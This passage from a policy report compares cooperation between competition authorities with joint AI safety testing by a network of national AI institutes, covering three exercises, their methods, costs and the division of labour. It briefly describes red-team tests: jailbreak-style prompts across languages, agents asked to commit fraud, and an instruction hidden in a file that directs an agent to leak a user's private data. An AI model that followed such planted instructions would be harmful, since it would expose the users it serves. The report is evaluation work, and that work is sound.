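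The closest cooperation takes place within regions. The OECD and ICN describe the European Union, which has both shared law and a central authority with its own staff, as the most integrated example. But they also cite the Nordic countries, and Australia and New Zealand, as examples of deep cooperation, and these rely on arrangements between national authorities. Permission to share information and long familiarity between authorities seem to matter more than a central office.

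Respondents' priorities for future work support the same conclusion. Offered twelve options for future OECD work, they gave the highest priority to tools that would make parallel investigations cheaper and more consistent, followed by model laws for exchanging confidential information without a company's consent. The options did not include a central office for cases, so the answers cannot show that authorities would have rejected one. Some respondents wanted the ICN to provide an accessible, up-to-date list of contacts. A clerk could maintain it, but without one, case teams can lose valuable time trying to reach officials who have left.

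### Three joint tests of AI models

In a merger review, each authority runs its own investigation and can finish it even if the others drop out. The AI institutes have tried working together more closely, with several contributing to a single test. Their network has published three such exercises.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) set out to code every member's part in all three exercises from the published reports, but its coding of the pilot is incomplete because that report names only the leads. The pilot included results in Swahili and Yoruba, with no recorded African role in analysing them. Adan also co-wrote the 2024 proposal for a secretariat.

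All of the network's ten members except the United States produced the three pieces of work in the next table. The table omits the cybersecurity part of the February 2025 exercise.

| | Safety in different languages, February 2025 | Fraud and data leaks, July 2025 | Cybersecurity, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | Singapore | Singapore | United Kingdom |
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models | Two unnamed open models |
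| Material | 699 prompts, in up to ten languages | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | 119 hacking exercises |
| Who ran the main tests | Singapore | Singapore | United Kingdom, EU and Australia |
| Who ran extra tests | Australia and Japan | France and South Korea | None recorded |
| Software | Singapore's Moonshot | Singapore's Moonshot | Britain's Inspect |

It is slightly unclear who led the February exercise. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) credits Singapore, whereas *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) also names Japan and the United Kingdom as leads.

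The February exercise tested whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in other languages, such as Malay. The prompts covered violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts or checked machine translations of them. Singapore then ran the tests, had another AI model mark the answers, and sent the results to the other institutes with a guide and a calculator for the scores. Each institute had people check the answers in one to three languages.

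Both models were somewhat less safe in most other languages than in English. The organisers were more interested in the method, which proved hard to keep uniform. A literal translation could leave an English name in the middle of a Japanese prompt. Most languages had few annotators to check the answers, and annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. The institutes had to add a "not applicable" category halfway through because some answers fitted neither original category. Australia and Japan also repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese on their own systems to see whether the computing set-up affected the results.

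### Testing agents together

The July 2025 exercise tested AI agents and was the network's largest, according to *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). In some tasks in the Singapore-led part, testers asked an agent to commit fraud. In others, they gave it a harmless job, such as reading a file, but hid an instruction in the file to send the user's private data to a stranger.

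Members had to translate the agents' simulated tools, about 1,000 of them, as well as the tasks. If a translator changed a customer's name in the task but not in the tool, the agent could not find the customer and would fail for a reason unrelated to safety. The Canadian team found that mixing Farsi, which runs right to left, with computer code made the translations much more tiring to check.

The annotators also needed common definitions. For example, an agent might send a patient's records to a doctor without removing the name. An institute that counted this as a leak would report a lower safety score than one that did not, even if the agents had behaved identically. Seah and colleagues advise settling such cases before testing starts. The two AI models that marked the results could not settle them, since their marks differed from the human annotators' in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending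 on the model and language.

In the cybersecurity part, the British, EU and Australian testers agreed on a common starting set-up and then changed one setting at a time. Most of these changes made little difference. One exception was temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Raising it made one model noticeably worse and had little effect on the other. In its tests on fraud and data leaks, South Korea found that temperature made no significant difference to the model it used. The institutes therefore could not assume that using the same temperature for every model made the comparison fair.

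Ordinary faults also affected the scores. The instructions for one exercise called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a result. Error messages pointed to possible technical problems in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. Each full set of tests took so long that the testers had time to try only two variations of the agents' instructions and two variations of their tools.

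The work was divided unevenly. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found that the lead institutes always ran the models themselves, while Kenya and Canada had no recorded part in running them. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the July exercise, but Singapore ran and scored them with its own software. The automatic marking was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the Kenyan participants, who were best able to notice its mistakes in Kiswahili, had little control over it. The published records do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Canada is a wealthy country, which suggests that national wealth does not fully explain who ran the models.

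There seems to have been no fourth exercise. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found none by November 2026, sixteen months after the third. NIST (2026) describes the December 2025 meeting as an exchange about best practices, and UK AISI mentions no new joint test in its account of the 2026 meeting in Seoul. The members ran three exercises in about eight months and then turned to written guidance. This would make sense if joint tests were harder than written guidance to sustain with borrowed staff. But the network's leadership and political priorities changed over the same period, and members may have tested models together without publishing the results.

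### What could a lead institute do?

Joint work on live cases and joint AI tests have some of the same needs, but authorities can divide a merger review more easily than institutes can divide a test.

| Need | In a merger review | In a joint AI test | Can a lead institute meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping data secret | Each authority keeps its own files and shares them under a waiver | Somebody must keep questions away from developers and the public | Yes, if the others trust it and it keeps the job for years |
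| Common software and test sets | Hardly any | Essential | Yes |
| Computing power | Small | Large | Yes for its own tests; others may need money or access |
| Speed | Legal deadlines | Useful soon after a model's release | Only if trained people are ready |
| Repeating old work | Rarely necessary | Necessary for tracking change | With difficulty, unless it has a standing team |

Software is the easiest need to meet. Moonshot and Inspect belong to national institutes that maintain them for their own use, and other members can use them too. The testers in July used the American institute's version of one set of hacking exercises, although the United States took no part in the testing. A central office could hardly have improved on this arrangement, though members would have to find a replacement if an institute stopped maintaining its software.

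Computing costs are harder to share. In the cybersecurity part, each model had ten attempts at each of 119 exercises and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) per attempt. The maximum for one model in one set-up was almost 3 billion tokens, although many attempts used far fewer than the limit. The testers found that more than five attempts added little certainty and that success levelled off before 1 million tokens. Limiting each model to five attempts of 1 million tokens would cut the maximum to about 600 million, a fifth as much. This saving may not last, because more capable models might make good use of a larger allowance.

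An institute with a large budget can pay for such tests, but then it also decides how to run them. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of an exercise. Members could support this through a common fund or by lending one another computer time. Managing the fund would be a small administrative job, like the ICN Secretariat's work on travel grants.

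The organisers of the February exercise had little to keep secret because they used public tests and published their adapted versions. That made the work easy to check, but a developer could now train a model on the questions, deliberately or by accident. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the guidance the network completed for its Seoul meeting, warns that such a model may score higher than it would on unseen questions, and suggests keeping questions or answers private. Test questions about biological weapons or hacking could also help someone do harm.

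Competition authorities suggest one way to manage without a central store of test questions. Each institute could keep its own secret questions, run them on the model and give the others only the scores and a description of the method. But the other institutes could not check the questions, and a government might suspect that a foreign institute had been lenient with its own country's companies. If members wanted one common secret test, a single institute could keep it for many years, or the members could employ a neutral custodian. Handing the test to a different country every time the coordinator changed would make little sense.

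The organisers of the published exercises were studying methods, so they had no deadline for judging a new model. They published the full report on the February exercise in June. An evaluator who wants to inform a decision about a new model cannot take four months to write up the results, or wait until the model is released to look for Telugu speakers. Officials in a merger review already have the authority, staff and legal duty to begin work when the companies file. An AI institute can prepare similarly by keeping its own testers and translators available. A central office would add speed mainly if the national institutes could not do this.

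The need to repeat old tests is the best argument for permanent staff. To find out whether newer agents are less likely to commit fraud, somebody has to run the same tasks in the same way on each new model, which the network has not done. Seah and colleagues warn against directly comparing even the February and July results, because the models, subjects and languages had changed.

Adding one model to the fraud and data-leak test would produce 1,404 results to check, 156 in each of nine languages. At an assumed ten minutes per result, checking them would take 234 hours. Ten models a year would take 2,340 hours, or only about one and a half full-time posts. Someone would also have to run the models, fix broken tools and keep the instructions unchanged, so a realistic team might have several people.

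Working-group volunteers would struggle to repeat old tests, because the work brings little credit and the people who know how a test worked may have moved on. Members could employ a small shared team, or a lead institute could do the job if its government funded the same few people for several years, regardless of who was coordinating the network. Either team would still need national institutes to lend it people who can read Kiswahili, Farsi or Telugu.
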